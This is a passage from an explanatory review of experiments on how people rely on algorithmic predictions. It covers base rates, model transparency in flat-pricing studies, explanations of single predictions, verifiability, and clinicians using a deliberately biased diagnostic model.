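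In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice only about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and about 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. So they noticed some of the difference in quality, even though they had no other source for the right answer.

The rarity of an event also affects whether a prediction is likely to be right. The *base rate* is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. Von Felten and colleagues illustrate it with breast cancer screening, where about 1% of the women have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women:

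- 10 have cancer, and the test flags 8 of them.
- 990 don't have cancer, and the test flags 99 of them by mistake.

Only 8 of the 107 women with a positive result (about 7%) have cancer, while 891 of the 893 negative results are correct. A negative result from this test therefore warrants much more reliance than a positive one. Many people, including doctors, assume that a positive result is about 80% likely to be right, a mistake called *base-rate neglect*.

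A model can pick up a similar bias from its training data. Von Felten and colleagues trained one model on equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue fever, and another on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. Their 46 participants learned that colds were very common and dengue very rare in Europe, then diagnosed 60 patients with the help of each model. The researchers selected predictions so that each model was right for half of its patients.

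| Training data | Correct advice adopted after a wrong first answer | Correct first answer kept despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each disease | 55% | 58% |
| Mostly dengue | 12% | 75% |

With the dengue-heavy model, participants gave up about a quarter of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but fixed only 12% of their mistakes when it was right. Compared with the other model's advice, its advice also doubled their odds of diagnosing dengue rather than a cold. As they went through the cases, they increasingly chose dengue even before seeing the advice. So they gradually picked up the model's bias even though they resisted many of its individual predictions.

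The researchers attribute the 12% partly to participants noticing the bias and losing faith in the model. But they had told participants that dengue was very rare, while their test data contained about equal numbers of the three diseases. A participant who believed them had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, and the researchers counted this as under-reliance whenever the patient did have dengue. The experiment is better evidence that a biased model can shift people's own judgements than that people rejected its predictions too often.

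### Money, time and blame

Small payments for correct answers don't seem to change how often people follow a model. Yin and colleagues gave some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50. This did not detectably change how often they followed the model, either before or after they learned its accuracy. Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might have an effect.

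There is less direct evidence on time pressure and blame. In a theoretical paper that Salvador also describes, a team led by the University of Bath proposes that time pressure encourages managers to hand over too much of their thinking to generative AI, while accountability encourages them to question its answers. The team did not measure either effect. The claim about time pressure fits the aviation research that linked complacency to competing tasks, although having several tasks is not the same as being short of time.

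Accountability could also have the opposite effect from the one the Bath team proposes. An officer who must defend her decisions may study each prediction more closely, or she may follow the model because a bad decision is easier to defend if the model recommended it. The effect probably depends on whether her superiors ask how she reached a decision or only whether she overrode the model.

### Which factors track whether a prediction is right?

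The table shows which factors can help a person decide when to override, and how well experiments support each factor's effect on reliance.

| Factor | Does it track whether a particular prediction is right? | How well do experiments support its effect on reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each prediction | Yes, if right predictions get higher scores than wrong ones | Moderately: clear in Zhang and colleagues' small experiment |
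| Rarity of the predicted event | Yes, if people know the base rate and use it | Weakly: 46 people, with misleading base rates |
| Confidence in oneself | Partly, if it matches one's own accuracy | Well for the direction, less well for the size |
| Difficulty of the case | Only if the model copes with hard cases better than the person | Well, but only for counting people in photographs |
| Agreement with one's own answers | Poorly, if person and model make the same mistakes | Moderately, for people who don't know the model's accuracy |
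| Stated or observed accuracy | No, it is the same for every prediction | Well: three preregistered experiments with 3,793 people |
| Small payments | No | Yin and colleagues found no effect |
| Time pressure and blame | No | Hardly tested directly |

Of the factors that influence whether people follow a model's predictions, its overall accuracy has the strongest experimental support. But to decide when to override the model, a person needs a sign that a particular prediction is doubtful and an answer of their own that is more likely to be right.

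## Does a transparent model help people follow it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong?

Showing people how a model works can help them predict its output. But in the main experiments on the subject, it did not make them follow the model more closely when it was right, and it sometimes made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Many researchers had hoped for more from *interpretability*, the degree to which people can understand a model well enough to use that understanding. They hoped, for example, that an admissions officer who can see how the model arrives at 40 for an applicant would be better able to judge whether that figure makes sense.

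### What is interpretability for?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questions researchers' frequent claim that people need to understand a model before they can trust it. He objects that "trust" can mean several things. If it means confidence that the model will perform well, good test results should be enough without interpretability. If it means feeling at ease with the model, that feeling may serve no purpose.

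A third meaning of trust is being comfortable handing over control. Lipton says this requires people to know which cases the model gets right as well as how many. People lose nothing by deferring to a model that errs only where they also err, but someone should keep checking a model that errs on cases people find easy.

Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that kept them alive. Overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk might well notice it.

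Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with hundreds of variables is not interpretable by this standard, even though each step is simple. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this category and notes that the mental effort of tracing a decision strictly limits which models fit it.

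Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that researchers can't measure interpretability directly. They can only change how a model looks to people and measure what people then do. The published version of 2021 asks about three outcomes:

- how well people can predict the model's output
- how closely they follow it when following it would help them
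- how well they notice and correct its large mistakes

### Pricing flats with a visible or hidden formula

In the first of four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, 1,250 American crowdworkers estimated what flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. One group had no model. The other four groups had a linear model that used either two of the facts or all eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden (a "black box"). The two-feature model was

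price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers built the two-feature and eight-feature models to be almost equally accurate. They picked ordinary flats for which both models gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the four groups on these flats came from how the model looked rather than what it predicted.

Participants practised on ten flats and learned the real prices. They then judged twelve new ones without feedback, ten ordinary and two odd. For each flat they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two measures:

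simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate of the price|

The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A small simulation error means the person can anticipate the model. On an ordinary flat, a small deviation means the person's estimate stayed close to the model's. The table gives the averages for the ten ordinary flats, along with how far people's estimates were from the real prices.

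| What participants saw | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

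People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, as the researchers had expected. Their predictions were still off by $132,000 on average. Anyone who did the arithmetic would have come within $50,000 every time, so many of them must have guessed. People who saw eight coefficients predicted the model's output worse than people who saw no coefficients.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more. A planned comparison between the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box showed no significant difference in how far people deviated from the models' predictions (p = 0.5). Based on the reported figures, the visible model brought people at most about $10,000 closer to its predictions, if at all.

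Participants with a model would have done better by following it more closely. The predictions they saw missed the real prices by about $165,000 on average, while their own estimates missed by at least $232,000. They still did much better than people without a model.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two flats tested whether people could correct a large mistake. The researchers invented one of them, a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model gives

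3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom instead of three, the same flat would have a predicted price of $816,000. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however many the flat already has and however little space they leave. This works for ordinary flats, where extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms, but not for this one. Four real one-bedroom flats of 750 to 925 square feet in the experiments sold for between $649,000 and $1.17 million, so $1.5 million is almost certainly too high.

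People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not see them (p = 0.003). The researchers had expected the coefficients to help people correct the price, although they did not preregister a direction. Someone who knows that each bathroom adds $350,000 can work out that the two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of the price, and should be able to take most of it off.

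The other odd flat was a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and it sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model about $1.1 million. All four groups deviated from the model by similar amounts, but the estimates of people who saw the coefficients were further from the sale price. This can happen because an estimate $200,000 above the model's deviates as much as one $200,000 below it, but is much further from the sale price. People who had no model estimated this flat's price most accurately.

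### Why did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting it?

Manhattan prices may have confused participants from elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones. People who saw the two-feature formula were again the best at predicting the model's output, but again followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box (p = 0.63). Those who saw coefficients again corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom flat less (p < 0.001).

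In the third experiment, 999 people estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they learned anything about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates, which let the researchers calculate weight on advice. The order mattered because, in a small pilot, people who had seen the two-feature formula began to price later flats much as the model would, before seeing its predictions for them. Learning from the model in this way is often useful, but it would have distorted the comparison.

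This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the odd flats about as much as everyone else. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people who have already priced a flat themselves have probably paid attention to its layout. Second, they saw their own first estimate on the screen when they gave their final one, whereas participants in the earlier experiments saw their guess of the model's prediction. Either number can act as an *anchor*, pulling later estimates towards it. In the earlier experiments, people who knew the formula could guess the model's inflated price fairly well. People with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and these lower guesses may have drawn their final estimates closer to a sensible price.

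The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. It removed this anchor by not asking anyone to guess the model's prediction. For the odd flats, half of the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. The researchers also invented a stranger flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table shows the average estimates.

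| Flat | Model's price | Formula visible, no warning | Black box, no warning | Formula visible, warning | Black box, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.52 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.14 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the formula gave estimates about $110,000 higher on both flats than those who didn't. Anchoring on a guess of the model's output can't explain this, because nobody had made one. With the warning, the gap disappeared on the larger flat and fell to about $50,000 on the smaller one, where the difference was no longer statistically significant.

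The researchers think the cause is information overload, by which they mean that the numbers on the screen distract people from the flat itself, not that people have too much to remember. This fits their first two experiments, in which the people who saw all eight coefficients, and so had the most to look at, were the worst at predicting the model's output, followed the model least and made the largest errors on ordinary flats. However, the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and in the first experiment the groups with a model differed in accuracy by at most about 1% of the average price.

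The fourth experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. A sum that adds up neatly to $1.5 million might also make the price look justified, and a warning would counteract that too. The researchers did not record what participants looked at or thought about. Their warning also appeared only on flats that the model had overpriced, and it was close to an instruction to adjust. A real system that flags unusual cases would also flag some that the model gets right, and people might then override good predictions. But the warning also lowered the estimates of people who saw no formula, so it could be useful even if overload is not the cause.

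### Understanding a model and complying with it

Suppose two buyers use the two-feature model to price nine ordinary flats and one with three bathrooms. The first buyer understands how the formula treats bathrooms, so she follows the predictions for the ordinary flats and rejects the tenth. The second doesn't know how the model works, follows all ten predictions, and overpays for the last flat. Higher compliance would therefore not show that people understood a model. A company that judged a transparent model by how often staff followed it would rate the second buyer's decisions above the first's.

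People who understand an algorithm better may follow it less. In Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues' *Keep It Mystic?*, people in a laboratory made forecasts with advice from an algorithm that was simple but optimal for the task. When the researchers explained how it worked, participants understood it better but valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts. They may have thought that such a simple method couldn't be good. In later experiments, reported in *The risk of algorithm transparency* (2022), Lehmann and colleagues gave people identical advice from algorithms of different complexity. They concluded that the effect of transparency on the use of advice depends on how complex the algorithm is.

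People can also follow a model more often when they understand it less. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared an interpretable model with an uninterpretable one in a field experiment at a large fashion company (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). According to MIT Sloan, employees accepted the uninterpretable model's advice more often and found it harder to question.

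Even in the flat-price experiments, the effect of transparency on compliance is less settled than the main result suggests. The planned comparison was between two models that differed both in their number of features and in whether people could see the coefficients. When the researchers instead compared everyone who saw coefficients with everyone who did not, those who saw them stayed further from the model's predictions on ordinary flats in the first experiment (p = 0.016) but closer in the third (p = 0.041). In the third experiment, they also gave the model's advice an average weight of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the two-feature black box and 0.60 for the eight-feature one. Whether transparency raises or lowers compliance may therefore depend on when people see the model and whether they have already made their own estimate.

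### Do later experiments agree?

Two later teams also found that transparency had little effect on how much people rely on a model. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two preregistered judge-advisor experiments in which 1,511 online participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. Participants received advice from an AI that was better at the task than people are. Some also saw which facts most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Half of the groups learned the true outcome after each case.

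Information about how the AI worked did not reliably increase the weight people gave its advice. Feedback on outcomes did, but neither had much effect on accuracy. The feedback also led some people to adjust their answers past the AI's prediction or away from it. People who had followed the AI and then learned that their own first answer had been better often went against its advice in later cases.

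Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether seeing inside a model makes people more willing to choose it. Their 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. The model was a *generalized additive model*, which works out a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up:

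prediction = baseline + f₁(temperature) + f₂(time of day) + …

Because each contribution depends on one feature, the researchers could draw it as a curve or a set of bars. Among participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen these graphs chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not (p = 0.72). Being able to adjust the predictions made a much larger difference. When people could change each one by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they had to accept the predictions unchanged.

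People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors on average (109 bicycles against 116), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. Participants saw the graphs only once, before they began to predict, and may have barely looked at them.

Unlike the flat-price experiments, the study by Bohlen and colleagues included no planted mistakes, so it provides little evidence about correcting a model. They report that 68 participants were more accurate than the model, and that 67 of these had access to its predictions. They take this as a sign that people can find and fix a model's weaknesses. But 165 participants could both see the predictions and change them, so only about 40% of them beat the model. Small random changes would also beat the model fairly often over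 just 20 predictions.

Researchers still often judge interpretability by whether people can predict a model's output. This is better than asking people to rate explanations, because *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that such ratings did not predict how well people could anticipate the model. *ConSim* (2025) automates the test by replacing people with language models. The language model receives examples of another model's predictions, sometimes with explanations, and then predicts that model's output on new cases. This makes testing cheaper, but it measures only the first of the three outcomes, whether the output can be predicted. Predictability is not enough, because in the flat-price experiments the formula whose output people could predict best also made them worse at correcting its mistakes. A language model also may not overlook a detail such as a third bathroom the way a distracted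 person does.

### How far do the flat-price results apply?

The participants were lay people paid a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for careful arithmetic. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat whatever else was on the screen. The four experiments included only three odd flats, two of them invented, and the model overpriced all three for the same reason. The results might differ for a model that makes several kinds of mistake, or for mistakes that people can notice only if they know the formula. Anyone could see that the three-bathroom flat was strange, so people could correct its price without understanding the model.

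Visible coefficients can also be hard to understand, because a person has to know what else is in the model to read them correctly. In the eight-feature model, the total number of rooms had a negative coefficient because bedrooms and bathrooms were already included as separate features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this looked like a mistake to some participants and made them follow the model less. In a similar example from Lipton, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

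If overload is the main problem, showing people less information might help. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses mathematically how an algorithm could choose which facts about a case to show a decision-maker. It finds that simple methods come close to the best possible choice if people interpret each fact in isolation, but leaves open how people interpret them in practice.

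The coefficients did help the researchers find the model's flaw. They saw that the formula would overprice flats with too many bathrooms, and designed the odd flats accordingly. They had time to look for cases where the formula would fail, while participants had to price one flat after another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) recommends using interpretability in much this way. It argues that an interpretation should yield testable predictions of how a model will behave under changed conditions, which researchers can use to design harder tests and anticipate failures. A team that found the bathroom problem this way could fix the formula, or tell users not to rely on it for such flats, before anyone used it to buy a flat.

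## Do explanations of single predictions improve judgement or only agreement?

Explanations of single predictions mostly make people agree with the model more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. The main exceptions are tasks where the explanation gives people a quick way to check the answer. An explanation of a single prediction covers only that case, unlike the visible formula in the flat-price experiments. It might show why the model gave an applicant a 40, but not how the model treats applicants in general.

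Designers commonly use four forms. *Feature contributions* divide a prediction among the facts that went into it. The admissions officer might see:

prediction = 50 (average applicant) − 14 (test score) + 7 (work experience) − 3 (interview) = 40

*Highlights* mark the words in a text, or the regions of an image, that most influenced the prediction. On an image, they are often shown as a coloured heatmap. The officer could also see the past applicants most similar to this one and how they did, or a written reason, usually a sentence or two supporting the prediction.

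Developers can read each input's contribution directly from a simple model. For a complex one, they often use a method such as LIME, which makes many small changes to the case, records the resulting predictions, and fits a simple formula to them. The officer then sees the contributions from that formula, which only approximates the model.

### When people and model are equally accurate

Several early experiments found that people made better decisions when a model's predictions came with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in those experiments were more accurate than the people using them. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When a model is more accurate than its users, anything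 that makes them agree with it more often will raise their score, even if it doesn't improve their judgement.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model did about equally well. Online crowdworkers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people, who earned money for correct answers. On the reviews they also got a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do just by copying the model, which was right on 84%.

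The comparison group saw the model's prediction and its confidence score. Other participants also saw an explanation of the predicted answer, either highlighted words (for the reviews) or a short written argument (for the test questions).

| Task | People alone | Model alone | With prediction and confidence | With explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% (p = .24) |
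| Book reviews | 85% in a pilot | 84% | 2.2% relative gain over people alone | No significant change (p = .22) |
| Law school test | 67% in a pilot | 65% | 20.1% relative gain over people alone | No significant change (p = .64) |

The model's help made people more accurate, but the explanations had no detectable further effect. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the predicted answer raised accuracy where the model was right and lowered it where the model was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. The drop can be much larger than the rise without changing the total, because the model is usually right. It got 42 of the 50 reviews right. If highlights raised a person's accuracy by 2 percentage points on those 42 and lowered it by 10 points on the other 8, she would gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.80.

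For the book reviews, however, explanations improved participants' accuracy by 5% compared with confidence scores alone when the model was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the model's mistakes were easy to see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these mistakes to rely on the model less.

The researchers also tried to make explanations less one-sided. In one version, people saw the evidence for the two most likely answers. In another, they saw evidence for the second answer only when the model's confidence was low. This adaptive version made people agree less often with low-confidence predictions, but it did not make them significantly more accurate, since someone who rejects a prediction must still find the right answer. Highlights picked by hand by one of the researchers did not improve accuracy either, although on the beer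 reviews 53% of participants called these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the automatic ones.

Few participants seem to have used explanations to catch errors. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of written comments on how people had used the AI. Among those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% mentioned using the highlights to read faster.

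### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Perhaps people skip the checking because it isn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh three options: accepting the prediction, checking it with the help of the explanation, or doing the task themselves. One simple way to write the idea is

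value of an option = chance of being right × worth of a right answer − effort

The numbers below are invented. The effort of checking includes redoing the task when the prediction turns out to be wrong, averaged over all cases.

| Option | Chance of being right | Effort | Value if a right answer is worth 10 | Value if it is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the prediction | 80% | 0 | 8.0 | 40.0 |
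| Check with a difficult explanation | 95% | 3 | 6.5 | 44.5 |
| Check with an easy explanation | 95% | 1 | 8.5 | 46.5 |
| Do the task alone | 95% | 4 | 5.5 | 43.5 |

When a right answer is worth 10, a sensible person given the difficult explanation accepts the prediction without checking it. If the explanation were easier or a right answer were worth more, she would check the prediction. If the task took almost no effort, she would do it alone, and the explanation would make no difference.

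On this account, the earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved little effort. Bansal's participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlights could not save them much time. The law school questions were harder, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that the arguments given for the answers were too complicated to be worth checking.

Five studies with 731 online participants tested the account on mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. In the first study, 340 people saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with its path highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A second study added 170 people who read the path as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the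 maze.

The researchers report estimates from a statistical model instead of percentages, and the size of the estimates suggests that they are differences in log-odds. If so, the highlighted path divides the odds of accepting a wrong answer by 5.7, which would lower a 50% chance of accepting one to 15%.

| Comparison | Mazes | Odds of accepting a wrong answer fell by a factor of | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
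| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
| 50 cents per right answer instead of 1 cent | Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

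On the hard mazes, where it saved the most work, the highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. The written directions did no better than no explanation. The intervals for the easy and medium mazes are wide, so they don't rule out a benefit there too.

The bottom row comes from a separate study of 114 people. That study qualifies Yin and colleagues' finding that paying 10 cents per correct answer did not change how often people followed a model. Larger payments, or a task where checking is practical, may make people more careful.

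In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it hit a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. That figure is based on only 45 decisions, because 15 people saw this version and each got three wrong answers from the software. We can also learn little about real systems from this result, because software that could detect that its path crossed a wall would not have recommended that path.

The ordinary highlights were also unusually good explanations, because the researchers gave every wrong answer a visibly impossible path. Before the mazes, they had tried to show the same effect in two preregistered studies that used questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because no large effect appeared, and concluded that people could skim even the longer passages too easily for the explanation to save effort. That may be right, but they revised their account after it had failed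 once. As Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), developers have few kinds of explanation that are much easier to check than the task is to do.

### Can the person verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer. For many decisions, an explanation that lets someone verify the answer may be impossible.

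Two of their examples explain a prediction by highlighting text. In the first, a model answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. A reader can check the answer by reading that sentence alone. In the second, a model says a film review is positive and highlights a passage praising the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to discover this, so the highlight doesn't spare her the original task.

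A path through a maze, like the sentence about Ulm, lets people check an answer. Finding the way through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can trace a proposed path and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. But a path can verify only some answers. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them would not settle it. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

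Suppose a judge sees that a model gives a defendant a 70% risk of re-arrest. The explanation starts from an average of 40%, then adds 20 points for three earlier arrests and 10 for being 22 years old. She can confirm his age and record, and she may find the weights reasonable. But she still can't tell whether he is one of the 70 in 100 such defendants who will be arrested again, because that depends partly on events that she can't observe and the model has no data on. The admissions officer has the same problem with her sum, 50 − 14 + 7 − 3.

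If people can verify answers, even a poor model is useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, with explanations that always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can take its answer in that tenth of cases and do the rest herself:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes how the model really worked. Many of them treat faithfulness as essential, but Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to a single decision. Someone shown a path through a maze wouldn't need to know how the software found it, because the path is correct if it reaches the exit.

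Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 comparisons from published experiments. By their count, the explanation let people verify the model's prediction in five, and in all five, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 comparisons. Those three include Bansal's reviews and test questions, and in each of them people did just as well with predictions and confidence scores alone. This pattern fits their argument, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations before an experiment begins.

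They also accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a bad prediction without verifying a good one. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. They expect this to help only rarely, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons, as with the film review, and because a model can be right even when its explanation looks wrong. A person who rejects a prediction for its explanation may therefore be rejecting a correct answer.

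### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice an explanation that pointed to the wrong part of the body. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

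The clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one such model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model. For the age-biased model, these included bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs.

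| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Clinicians did 11 points worse with the biased model than with no AI. The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat. But even with a 7.2-point gain, clinicians would still have done about 4 points worse than with no AI.

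This result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The participants had medical training, and the highlighted bones were a visible sign of the problem. But a heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the prediction, so the clinician has to work out that bone density indicates age and that the model used age to predict pneumonia. The study used written cases rather than real patients, and clinicians who worked with the biased model for months might notice the pattern.

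### Do newer studies change the picture?

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that explanations add little to a prediction. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments on explainable AI (XAI) with 4,589 participants. People performed little better with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, and studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument, because the same type can let people check the answer in one task and not in another, as with the highlights for Einstein's birthplace and the film review. But it doesn't test the argument, which would require sorting the experiments by whether people could check the answer.

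Specialists reading scans show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions. Adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The experiment is one of only eight studies, 15.7% of those covered, that the review considers to be at low risk of bias.

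Some studies do find benefits, including *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, groups of lay people interpreting radiology reports were more likely to reach the experts' answer by majority vote when they had explanations. That analysis combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show that explanations helped people catch the AI's errors.

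*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews 20 papers on explanations. Several reported more trust and reliance, especially in complex visual tasks, while others reported more mental effort or slower work. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026) concludes that engaging with advice is valuable but has drawbacks, which fits the trade-off that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe. The 2026 paper also criticises researchers for neglecting realistic decisions, so these results may not apply to work where people have more time and more at stake.

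### Explanations for other purposes

Defenders of explanations can reply that helping someone with the next decision is only one use for them. Fok and Weld limit their argument to such decisions and list other purposes, including debugging, audits, legal compliance and learning something new about the task. None of the experiments above tested explanations for these purposes.

An explanation can help a person contest a decision. Suppose a college rejects an applicant and tells her that the model subtracted 10 points because she had only one year of work experience. If she has worked for seven years, she can point out the mistake. The explanation lets her check the facts behind the decision, even though it doesn't show how well she would have done at the college. Fok and Weld note that the European Union's data protection law includes a provision often described as a "right to explanation"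 for automated decisions that significantly affect a person.

Faithfulness matters much more here than in the maze. If the explanation only approximates the model, the applicant may base her appeal on a fact that hardly affected her score, and an auditor may clear a model that relies on something it shouldn't.

Fok and Weld suggest that when the law requires a person to make the final decision but the model is more accurate, explanations could be useful precisely because they make people trust the model. Bansal and colleagues object to using explanations this way. They write that if an explanation merely reassures a doctor into agreeing, the arrangement is "deeply unsatisfactory and ethically fraught", because the law was meant to ensure that the doctor used their own judgement.

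Debugging may be the most promising of these uses. A developer can look through hundreds of heatmaps and might notice that the model keeps highlighting bones, whereas a clinician sees one heatmap at a time, with a patient waiting. The developer can also correct the fault for every future patient, instead of relying on each clinician to catch it. But Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations also misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

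## When does a person with a model outperform both?

A person with a model outperforms both the person alone and the model alone when she adopts enough of its correct advice and still catches enough of its errors. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

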